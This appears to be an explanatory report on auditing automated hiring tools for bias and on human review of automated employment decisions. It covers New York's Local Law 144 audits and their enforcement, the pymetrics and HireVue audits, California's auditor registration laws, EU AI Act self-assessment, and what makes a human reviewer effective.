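lowest possible selection rate = people selected ÷ (people who applied + x)

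highest possible selection rate = (people selected + x) ÷ (people who applied + x)

An example in the city's rules shows how much an audit's result can depend on the people it leaves out. A tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. The audit leaves out 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640, or 27%, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

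On this assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. In the city's example, about 38 of the 250 would then be Black, and the ratio could be as low as 0.77, which would turn a pass under the four-fifths rule into a fail.

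Other audits used data that wasn't closely based on real applicants. The results in 16% of the reports came from test data, and in one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Another set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group. The department requires an explanation of where test data came from but has set no other requirements for its quality.

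Most reports (75%) used historical data, but it was often pooled from several employers, and readers usually could not tell how much came from the employer that had posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all appeared to have posted results from the same analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue.

Many auditors did not follow the rules closely. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when each group is compared with the most-selected one. Auditors apparently disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although employers must publish it.

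Readers could easily overlook these problems because some reports included a verdict. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

### How the city enforced the law

In June 2025 the department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for this work. She also said that it had not received many complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach", which she described as a way to maintain "a culture of compliance" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

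A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. The department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know that the employer used one. The law does not let her sue over a missing audit, so if the department does not enforce the audit requirement, probably nobody will.

In December 2025 the State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that found the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, but 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

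The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had already examined. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had made little use of its own enforcement procedures or of the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise it lacked.

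These 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so they had all made some effort to comply. The comparison shows that the department missed problems in the documents it read, but not how many other employers should have published an audit and did not.

Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to start investigations or demand documents. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the department partly chose to wait for complaints, although its lack of money and expertise may have left it few alternatives.

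The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised, among other things, to train staff, track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller identified.

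DLA Piper tells employers that they may now face stricter enforcement, and Timko and Schmidt advise them to prepare for it. Both have a commercial interest in saying so. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample. The department may well read audits more carefully in future, but an employer that publishes no audit has less reason to worry as long as the department does not look for missing ones.

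### Why an employer might hide a bad result

A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence in court, and no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish audits under a local law. An employer that publishes a bad result could therefore help someone bring a lawsuit much more expensive than the fine for withholding it. That fine is at most $1,500 a day, and the city is unlikely to impose it. Wright and colleagues suggest that some lawyers may advise their clients to break the local law.

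Interviews with people in the industry support this. In late 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the US institute Data & Society studied how the law was working. Drawing on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the law has failed to create an effective auditing regime. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. Some also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. These are the impressions of a small group, but auditors have access to results that outsiders don't see.

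If employers withhold their worst results, the published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, but they do not know why, and the employer may simply have stopped using the tool. But more than half of the published audits in the later study included at least one low ratio, so fear of lawsuits evidently does not stop every employer from publishing poor results.

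That fear may also have eased since 2025, when the EEOC pulled back from enforcing disparate impact claims, leaving private lawsuits and state or city agencies as the main threats. Employers might now be more willing to publish poor results, but no study has yet tested this.

### What the law may have changed out of sight

An employer can respond to the law without publishing anything. One company told Wright and colleagues that it still used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The researchers think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers measure their results, discuss what their tools do and ask whether they need them.

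Audits that employers paid for and kept private may also have had an effect. An employer that learns of a low ratio and fears a lawsuit has a reason to ask the vendor to repair the tool, change its own cut-off or switch to another product. This would prevent some of the harm that audits are meant to prevent, but without making the employer accountable to applicants or the public. How often this happens is unknown, because the studies relied on published documents, brief replies from employers and a few interviews.

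Abandoning a tool does not necessarily make hiring fairer either. Someone still has to reject most applicants, and the law does not require an employer to publish selection rates for decisions that people make alone. In the earlier field experiment at large US companies, human recruiters also favoured applicants with typically White names. An applicant who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether a human recruiter would do better or worse.

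It is also unclear how many employers have kept up their audits. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, of which 13 had been followed by a newer report by early November 2024. Some of the other 12 may not yet have been due for renewal, and some employers may have stopped using the tool. The department keeps no public register that would show which employers have kept up, and several employers and auditors posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

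## Who carries out the audit, and what makes it independent?

New York requires an independent auditor but lets the employer or vendor choose and pay that auditor. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, independent auditors must not have helped develop the tool, worked for the employer or vendor, or held a financial interest in either. The law does not require any expertise, so in theory anyone who meets these conditions can sell bias audits. DCI, which sells them, recommends psychologists who specialise in employee selection and considers expertise in machine learning irrelevant to New York's audits. Calculating impact ratios does not take that expertise, but someone who knows nothing about machine learning would struggle to explain why a ratio is low.

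For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations involved in AI audits, received 152 answers to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leading figures. They distinguish between audits by a company's own staff, by contractors it hires, and by third parties, who have no contract with it. Companies use the term "third party" more loosely. The vendor HireVue writes in its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) that third parties routinely audit its tools. According to an announcement on HrTech Cube, however, HireVue itself engaged at least one of these auditors, DCI.

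Regulators can also inspect systems. The four arrangements compare roughly as follows.

| Who audits | Access to the system | Incentives | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own staff | Usually complete | They can repair faults early, but their employer wants to sell the product | What the vendor chooses to publish |
| An auditor the vendor pays | What the contract allows | The auditor needs the fee and may want repeat business | What the contract allows, which is often nothing |
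| A regulator | What its legal powers allow | It has nothing to sell, but has few staff and other priorities | Often only a general summary |
| Researchers without permission | What any user or applicant can see | They are free to criticise, but striking results attract more attention | Usually the full results |

### The vendor's own tests

A vendor's own tests can be quite strict. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), a report by the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), describes HireVue's. HireVue sees no evidence of a meaningful gap if the impact ratio is above 0.8 in a sample of at least 400 people, with at least 50 in each group. If a gap is both large and statistically significant, HireVue does not release the assessment. If the evidence is mixed, it advises customers not to use the assessment to reject anyone. This procedure avoids the main weakness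 of the four-fifths rule, which ignores sample size, but applicants have to trust HireVue to follow it.

When a company finds a problem in its own system, the public may never hear about it. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* gives the example of Amazon, which discovered that its CV-screening tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down. Amazon kept this to itself until a Reuters reporter found out a few years later. Shutting down the tool protected later applicants, but until the reporter found out, nobody outside the company could ask what had happened to earlier ones.

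### How a university audited pymetrics

In 2020 the start-up pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit its hiring software. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, call this a "cooperative audit", because outsiders examined the system with the company's help. They believed it might be the first publicly documented audit of its kind.

Applicants played 12 online games, and pymetrics's software compared their results with those of 50 to 100 high-performing employees in the same job. Before releasing a model, the company tested it on the game results of more than 10,000 people who had stated their race and sex. It promised that every model would have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at two cut-offs, the top 50% and the top 30%.

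The auditors set out to answer five questions:

1. Did the code calculate the impact ratio correctly?
2. Did the models use race or sex as an input?
3. Could an employer supply false or biased data and still get a model past the test?
4. Could a careless or malicious employee of pymetrics release a biased model?
5. Did the way pymetrics prepared its data make the test misleading?

The auditors received pymetrics' source code, internal manuals and records of seven completed projects, one of them with its full data. They did not tell the company in advance which tests they would run. The code was correct and the models did not use race or sex. When the auditors fed the system manipulated data, it either corrected the bias or blocked the model.

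On the fourth question, the auditors found that pymetrics' software did not stop a data scientist from uploading an unchecked model. To prevent this, the company required the data scientist to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second data scientist to review it before release. The auditors considered this reasonable protection.

On the fifth, the auditors looked at how pymetrics filled in missing game results. It used the median value for all players, which could have distorted the test because some racial groups had more missing results than others. The auditors tried other ways of filling the gaps, and the model still passed at cut-offs as strict as the top 20%. That result does not cover the imagined bank, which interviews only the top 5% of its applicants.

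Before the pymetrics audit began, the auditors agreed not to question the use of the four-fifths rule and not to test groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women. As computer scientists, they did not feel able to judge whether the games measured ability or predicted performance at work. They also did not examine the checks that pymetrics said it made on models after release, once real applicants had used them. A customer who read only that pymetrics had "passed the audit" could easily have assumed that someone had checked these things.

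The auditors of pymetrics worried that payment might appear to buy a good result. But few people could afford to do audits if only unpaid ones counted as objective. The team accepted the money as a grant to the university and received all of it before delivering its findings. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted report that the audit team wrote alone. The contract let the team publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problems.

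These terms protected the auditors from pressure over the result, but pymetrics still influenced what they saw by selecting the sample projects, five of them at random. The auditors also assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith, which Brookings argues auditors generally should not do. Four of the paper's eight authors also worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

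### The dispute over HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that scores recorded video interviews and games. Until early 2020, it was building models that used applicants' facial movements. *In re HireVue*, by the US privacy group EPIC, recounts the group's complaint that HireVue used secret algorithms and falsely denied using facial recognition.

In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited one use of HireVue's software, a set of ready-made assessments for students and other people early in their careers. The software gave each applicant eight scores, for qualities such as adaptability and drive. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered only those in between.

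ORCAA conducted its audit mostly by talking to HireVue's staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants. It asked them how the software could fail and what failure would mean for them. ORCAA and HireVue then ranked these concerns and agreed on remedies. ORCAA also reviewed documents about how HireVue built and tested its models. But it did not examine the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had not limited the auditors' access and that ORCAA had concentrated on how the software affected stakeholders.

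The audit led to at least one change. HireVue had been sending about 5% of videos to human reviewers because they contained too little speech to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened more often to applicants from some ethnic groups, largely because of very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began using software to score these answers, which closed the gap. It is unclear whether this helped the applicants, since fewer of them now reached a human reviewer and ORCAA did not report what scores they received.

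The dispute began in January 2021, when HireVue (2021) announced the results. ORCAA had written that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", meaning the ready-made ones it had audited. In its press release, HireVue replaced "the" with "[HireVue]", so the sentence seemed to cover all the company's assessments. HireVue also named the early-career assessment, but called it "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that this use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business and that the audit was not comprehensive.

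HireVue replied that it had made the report public and had specified which use ORCAA audited. Zuloaga added that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with the assessments most applicants took. Brookings still concluded that HireVue had misrepresented the audit, and objected that readers had to agree to a nondisclosure agreement to see the report. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors algorithms for bias, told The Markup that using the audit as marketing undermined "the legitimacy of the whole field".

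HireVue also announced in the same press release that it had removed facial analysis from new assessments. ORCAA recorded that the removal had begun before the audit, and HireVue attributed it to its own research, which found that analysing faces no longer added much to analysing language. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) might have led readers to think that the audit caused the removal.

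Brookings points out that academics with other sources of income did the more thorough of the two audits, while a firm that depends on such work did the less thorough one. Two cases are not enough to show that payment made the difference, especially since pymetrics also paid the Northeastern academics for their audit. The auditors also used different methods, and the Northeastern team had negotiated much stronger terms.

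A demanding auditor may also struggle to find clients. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing company ORCAA, told The Markup that companies most often turned her down because their lawyers feared losing "plausible deniability" if she found a problem they could not fix. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded another auditing company, said she had refused work when companies demanded to review her audit before its release.

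### What a regulator can find

A regulator can audit a vendor without depending on it for business. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited developers and providers of recruitment software and published its findings in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). The audits found that some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed people's sex or ethnicity, sometimes from just a name. Some collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building databases of potential candidates without their knowledge.

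The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. An auditor following New York's rules could have missed most of these problems, because those rules require selection rates and impact ratios, not a review of how a tool collects its data. But the ICO was enforcing data protection law, and a tool can handle data lawfully and still disadvantage a group.

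The companies took part voluntarily, although the ICO can also impose an audit by issuing an assessment notice under the Data Protection Act 2018. A vendor can replace a private auditor whose questions it dislikes, but not the regulator. The ICO's report does not match its findings to named companies, so a job applicant cannot use it to learn whether a particular tool had these faults. Regulators also need expertise in AI and discrimination, which the department that enforces New York's law has admitted it lacks.

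### Testing without permission

Researchers who audit without the vendor's permission avoid its conditions but don't get its help. Kun traces their method to matched-pair studies of discrimination by people such as landlords. In software audits, the pairs can be real or simulated users.

Outsiders can easily test a language model that anyone can use, such as those that Gao and colleagues tested, but a hiring product is harder. A researcher could send an employer matched pairs of invented applications, but would usually see only whether the employer replied, which might depend on the software, the recruiter or both. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who carries out such audits, told The Markup that auditors without access to a company's code also risk breaking laws on computer access.

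The advantage is that nobody can stop the researchers from naming a company. Raji said that *Gender Shades*, a study of facial recognition software, named companies such as IBM and Microsoft to start a public debate. But she found it "a bit sad" to depend so much on public outcry. Photographs make facial recognition errors easy to grasp, but the public has much less to see when a ranking places some applicants a few positions lower.

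### Is a weak audit worse than none?

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a system look safer or fairer than anyone has shown it to be. They fear that employers, regulators and applicants who see a favourable report will stop asking questions. Costanza-Chock and colleagues warn that people cannot easily verify a company's claim that its system has been audited, and that such claims may make bias and harm worse.

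Some of these claims go well beyond the evidence. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) reports an audit of the vendor Harver's tools under New York's bias audit law. In an accompanying public summary, Harver writes that the findings indicate compliance with the audit requirements, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". Compliance cannot ensure this, because the law sets no pass mark and does not require results for age or disability.

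Without agreed standards, it is hard to tell a good audit from a bad one. Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity runs a certification course for AI auditors, told HR Brew (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022) that the pymetrics and HireVue reports were "a consulting gig", not audits. Carrier has an interest in stricter certification, and he overlooks large differences between the two reports. In Brookings' view, clear standards might class ORCAA's work as a case study or a review rather than an audit.

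Even a limited audit can reveal facts that outsiders would not otherwise know. ORCAA's report revealed that HireVue had handled short answers differently and that employers used its scores to reject the lowest-ranked applicants. ORCAA also stated its limits clearly, and the problem was how HireVue presented them. Neither case shows whether employers became less careful after reading about an audit, the harm critics fear most.

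Supporters of AI auditing reply that financial auditing also began without agreed standards. In the 1930s the United States required companies that sold shares to the public to have their accounts audited, before the profession had settled what an audit must include. In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented much of its inventory, which its auditors had never inspected. The profession then told auditors to observe inventory counts, and adopted general standards in the 1940s. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a public body in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

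ORCAA accepted, without checking, HireVue's assurances that it had carried out the agreed remedies, much as the auditors at McKesson & Robbins had relied on that company's records.

Brookings lists three pressures on financial auditors that AI auditors largely lack: government enforcement, professional standards, and clients with a reason to want a rigorous audit. Investors lose money when accounts are false, and a bankruptcy can expose an auditor who missed a fraud. Ernst & Young's reputation suffered after it failed to detect an alleged $2 billion fraud at the payments company Wirecard. A biased hiring system is unlikely to bankrupt a company, and each rejected applicant sees only her own result. The history of financial auditing therefore supports imposing standards by law more than it supports waiting for auditors and their clients to develop them.

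Costanza-Chock and colleagues want lawmakers to require independent audits against clearly defined standards and to make companies disclose the main findings. They also recommend formally evaluating auditors and possibly accrediting them.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors, and the laws apply to far more than hiring. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency may investigate and remove an auditor from the register.

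AB 1405 allows the audited company to pay the auditor a reasonable fee, but it prohibits other interests that would be expected to impair the auditor's independence. Auditors may not assess a system they helped to build or operate. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for what the audit covers. Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit. An earlier version would have extended this ban for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped the extension. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of these requirements.

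AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to write a report that gives the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any important gaps in the evidence or access. Readers of HireVue's press release needed these details. But the auditor is only required to give the report to the company, and the company does not have to publish it. A company could still quote one favourable sentence and leave out the limitations.

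The law may also exclude many audits of hiring software. It covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. If a vendor commissions an audit only to meet New York's requirements or to reassure customers, the auditor probably does not need to register in California.

Business groups objected that the law came too early. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that auditors lacked objective standards and that a register without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said that the industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text does not fully resolve the Chamber's objection, because auditors must follow widely recognised standards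 only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The agency must also state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

The second law, SB 813, creates a more selective status for auditors with proven expertise, called "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish criteria for designating them by 1 January 2028. They may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee must not depend on the result. They must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding.

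SB 813 does not require companies to undergo an audit or to use one of these organisations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework. It could help a careful employer choose whom to hire, but a vendor that wants an easier audit can hire an auditor outside the framework.

### Europe's reliance on self-assessment

The EU's AI Act usually lets providers of high-risk AI systems carry out the required assessment themselves. The provider is normally the vendor, or the employer if it develops a system for its own use. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act include many for recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and evaluating workers. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets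 the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market or into service.

For some products, a conformity assessment involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to do the checking. Article 43 sends employment systems down a different route, called internal control, which does not involve one. Under Annex VI, the provider itself must:

1. verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements;
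2. examine the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight;
3. verify that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after release match that documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking also found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system in an EU database. If the provider later modifies the system substantially, it must repeat the assessment. The CE marking on a hiring tool may rest entirely on the provider's own judgement, though someone who sees it might assume that an independent expert has tested the tool for bias.

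Self-assessment under the Act still differs from a vendor's private tests because the vendor must keep the technical documentation for ten years and give it to a national authority on request, so a regulator can later check the vendor's claims. The public sees the database entry and the declaration, but the vendor does not have to publish the full technical documentation. If the European Commission finds that internal control does not prevent or minimise the risks well enough, it can extend assessment by notified bodies to employment systems without a new act of the Parliament and Council.

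## How is human approval meant to prevent a wrong decision?

Even after a thorough audit, an employer does not know whether its system is right about a particular worker or applicant. The people who approve decisions are supposed to catch the remaining mistakes one case at a time. How many they can catch depends first on which cases they see and when.

### Four ways to involve a person

Employers can involve people in four main ways, which differ most in what happens if the person does nothing.

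| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every output | The decision waits | Those in any output the reviewer examines | Those about people the output leaves out |
| Reviewing selected cases | The selected decisions wait and the rest take effect | Those in the cases selected | Those in cases that look routine |
| Holding a veto | The decision takes effect | Those that someone notices in time | Those that nobody is looking for |
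| Hearing appeals | The decision stands | Those that the affected person recognises and contests | Those that she does not know about or dare to contest |

Even when a person must approve every output, wrong decisions can get through, depending on what counts as an output. If it is a ranking, as at the imagined bank, a recruiter who reads only the top 20 files can remove a weak applicant but won't see a strong one whom the system ranked too low.

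The ICO found this pattern when it talked to more than 30 UK employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Because the employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, the findings do not show how common this is.

A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice he concentrates on the green applicants, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red applicants' rejections as rubber-stamped, even though a human clicked the button. It also does not count helping to configure a tool as meaningful human involvement, since that work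 was done long before anyone applied.

Reviewing selected cases takes less time, but someone has to decide how to select them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes conformal prediction, in which the software produces a set of possible answers that will contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains only "reject", the software rejects the applicant. If it contains both "reject" and "interview", a person chooses.

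This method sends doubtful cases to a person, but the software can also be wrong about cases it doesn't flag as doubtful. If it misses the licence on an applicant's CV, it may reject her without sending her case to a person. ORCAA audited a use of HireVue's software that had a similar gap, since human reviewers considered only applicants with middling scores.

A veto works best against obvious malfunctions. If a factory's time clocks fail and the system prepares warnings for an entire shift, a manager with a veto can stop them all at once, but the warnings will go out if she is on holiday that day.

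An appeal brings in the worker, who often knows most about the case. She can explain, for instance, that the system counted her hospital appointments as unauthorised absences. But she may already have lost her job by then, and she can appeal only if she knows there is something to contest. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that many employers had procedures for contesting recruitment decisions, but most of the privacy information the ICO reviewed did not properly explain how employers used applicants' data.

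Giving people a chance to respond can do little to prevent a wrong decision. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. MIDAS sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong when no human had taken part, compared with 44% when someone had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the review may not explain the whole gap. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

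### What the reviewer is for

Lawmakers often require a human reviewer without saying what the reviewer should achieve. Crootof and colleagues identify nine purposes a reviewer could serve. Four matter most here: correcting errors, giving reasons, respecting people's dignity and taking responsibility. The others include slowing a system down, protecting human jobs and simply showing that someone has done something about automation.

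Suppose a warehouse's system flags a worker for dismissal because she has missed her targets for three weeks. A reviewer could correct three kinds of error. The figures may be wrong because her scanner was broken. They may be right but misleading, because her supervisor had moved her to heavier goods. Or the targets may disadvantage a whole group, such as older workers, though a reviewer can rarely tell that from one worker's file.

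If the reviewer gives reasons, the worker can decide whether to accept the dismissal or how to fight it. The reviewer must understand how the system reached its result, but she doesn't need the power to change it. If she doesn't understand it, she can only make up an explanation afterwards, which may still persuade people. Research by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman found that legal decisions seemed less legitimate the more AI was involved. Crootof and colleagues infer from this that a human could make a decision appear more legitimate even if her explanation was inaccurate.

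The argument from dignity is that software treats a person as a collection of data. Some people believe a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it, a view the legal scholar Tal Zarsky called "neo-Luddite". Others value what the human does, such as listening to the worker and considering her circumstances.

A reviewer can fairly take responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise she may become what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a result she could not affect. A reviewer in that position may not feel responsible for the result. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less connected to the outcome.

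A reviewer can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. Suppose the warehouse has a human resources officer meet every worker before dismissal. She listens, explains the figures and answers questions, which gives workers reasons and some respect, but she cannot correct a mistake because head office has told her that its decisions are final. An analyst who checks the scanner logs and cancels mistaken flags may save several jobs, but the workers still on the list never hear from him. If a site manager signs the dismissal letters without reading them, his approval only provides someone to blame.

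Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what a reviewer is for, or to require the companies that design or use a system to do so. Without a stated purpose, it is hard to judge whether the reviewer is succeeding. They suspect that few companies would admit to wanting a reviewer who is there to absorb legal liability.

### What a reviewer needs to correct a mistake

Sterz and colleagues argue that a reviewer is effective only if she can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls her own attention and actions, and wants to do the job properly. In a workplace, this means she needs information, time, competence, authority and the freedom to disagree.

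Reviewers benefit most from information the system lacks. A reviewer who sees only the score and the figures behind it can check the arithmetic but has little reason to reach a different answer. In the warehouse, she would need the scanner's repair record, a list of the goods the worker was handling and the worker's account. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a recruiter reads every applicant's interview answers and can consult their CVs as well as the tool's ranking.

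The reviewer then needs time to consider this information and the competence to interpret it. Someone who understands the software but has never worked in a warehouse may not realise that heavy goods take longer to pick. Even a competent reviewer can make mistakes when she is tired or so bored by the job that her mind wanders.

Authority means being able to change the decision before it takes effect. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the reviewer influence. An objection form that nobody at head office reads would be one. A quota could have a similar effect, because a manager who must dismiss 5% of her staff can spare one worker only by dismissing another. Even a reviewer with authority may have conflicting duties. A human resources manager who has to correct unfairness but also invite only the best candidates may hesitate to invite someone the system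 scored poorly.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to disagree without being punished. The ICO took this position in 2019, according to Data Protection Report (2019), and Fox Rothschild (2025) reports similar advice from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions. Even without formal punishment, a reviewer who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system may approve a doubtful output because that is less work. She may also fear that she alone will be blamed if she overrides the system and is wrong. But Sterz and colleagues point out that having to explain a decision can make a reviewer more attentive.

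A reviewer who lacks one of these things may achieve little, even if she has all the others. If the bank's recruiter had four hours to review 400 files, she would have 36 seconds for each, and her expertise and authority would not make up for the lack of time.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The number of times a reviewer overrides a system is easy to count but is a poor measure of whether the review works. Suppose a system flags 500 workers for dismissal, 50 of them by mistake. Reviewer A studies the files and overrides 38 flags, 20 mistaken and 18 sound. Reviewer B also overrides 38 flags but picks them at random. Since one flag in ten is mistaken, B will override about four mistaken flags and 34 sound ones on average.

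| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Mistaken flags overridden | 0 | 20 | 3.8 |
| Sound flags overridden | 0 | 18 | 34.2 |
| Total dismissals | 500 | 462 | 462 |
| Mistaken dismissals | 50 | 30 | 46.2 |
| Mistaken share of dismissals | 10% | 6.5% | 10% |

Both reviewers override 7.6% of the flags, but 30 mistaken dismissals remain after A's review and about 46 after B's. B spares 38 people, yet a worker dismissed after B's review is just as likely to have been dismissed by mistake as one dismissed without any review. A does much better but still misses more mistakes than she catches.

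Some reviewers may override outputs for reasons unrelated to the case, though few would choose at random. Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed jobs who do so to feel "needed". A manager who knows her employer monitors her override rate might also override a few outputs to look diligent.

A low override rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, either. If only five of the 500 flags were mistaken, a perfect reviewer would override just 1%. The ICO's 2019 position allowed for this. As Data Protection Report describes it, employers should look for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and also cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. To distinguish A from B, the employer has to find out which flags were mistaken, for instance by investigating a sample of cases in depth.

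### Too many decisions to review

Reviewing all 500 flags would take 250 hours at 30 minutes a case, or more than six weeks of full-time work, but only about 17 hours at two minutes a case. A reviewer with 30 minutes might read the worker's record, ask whether her scanner was faulty and phone her supervisor, while one with two minutes can do little more than read what the system has already produced.

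Hiring can involve far more cases. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. A recruiter who spent 30 minutes on each would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years. Even at two minutes each, she would need more than eight weeks.

Employers buy these systems largely to avoid reviewing cases themselves, so carefully reviewing every case removes much of the saving. The ICO found this tension most noticeable when employers rejected people. It cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

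According to Technology's Legal Edge (2026), a legal blog, employers with many applicants will often find it impractical to give a human a genuine role in every decision. The blog suggests that many will instead have to accept that their decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards the law then requires.

Some decisions suit individual review better than others. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), whether a person can feasibly intervene depends partly on how often they have to, how much effort it takes and the consequences of a delay. An employer can usually delay a dismissal for a few days to review it, but not the assignment of tomorrow's shifts. A checklist from EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter checks where it is low.

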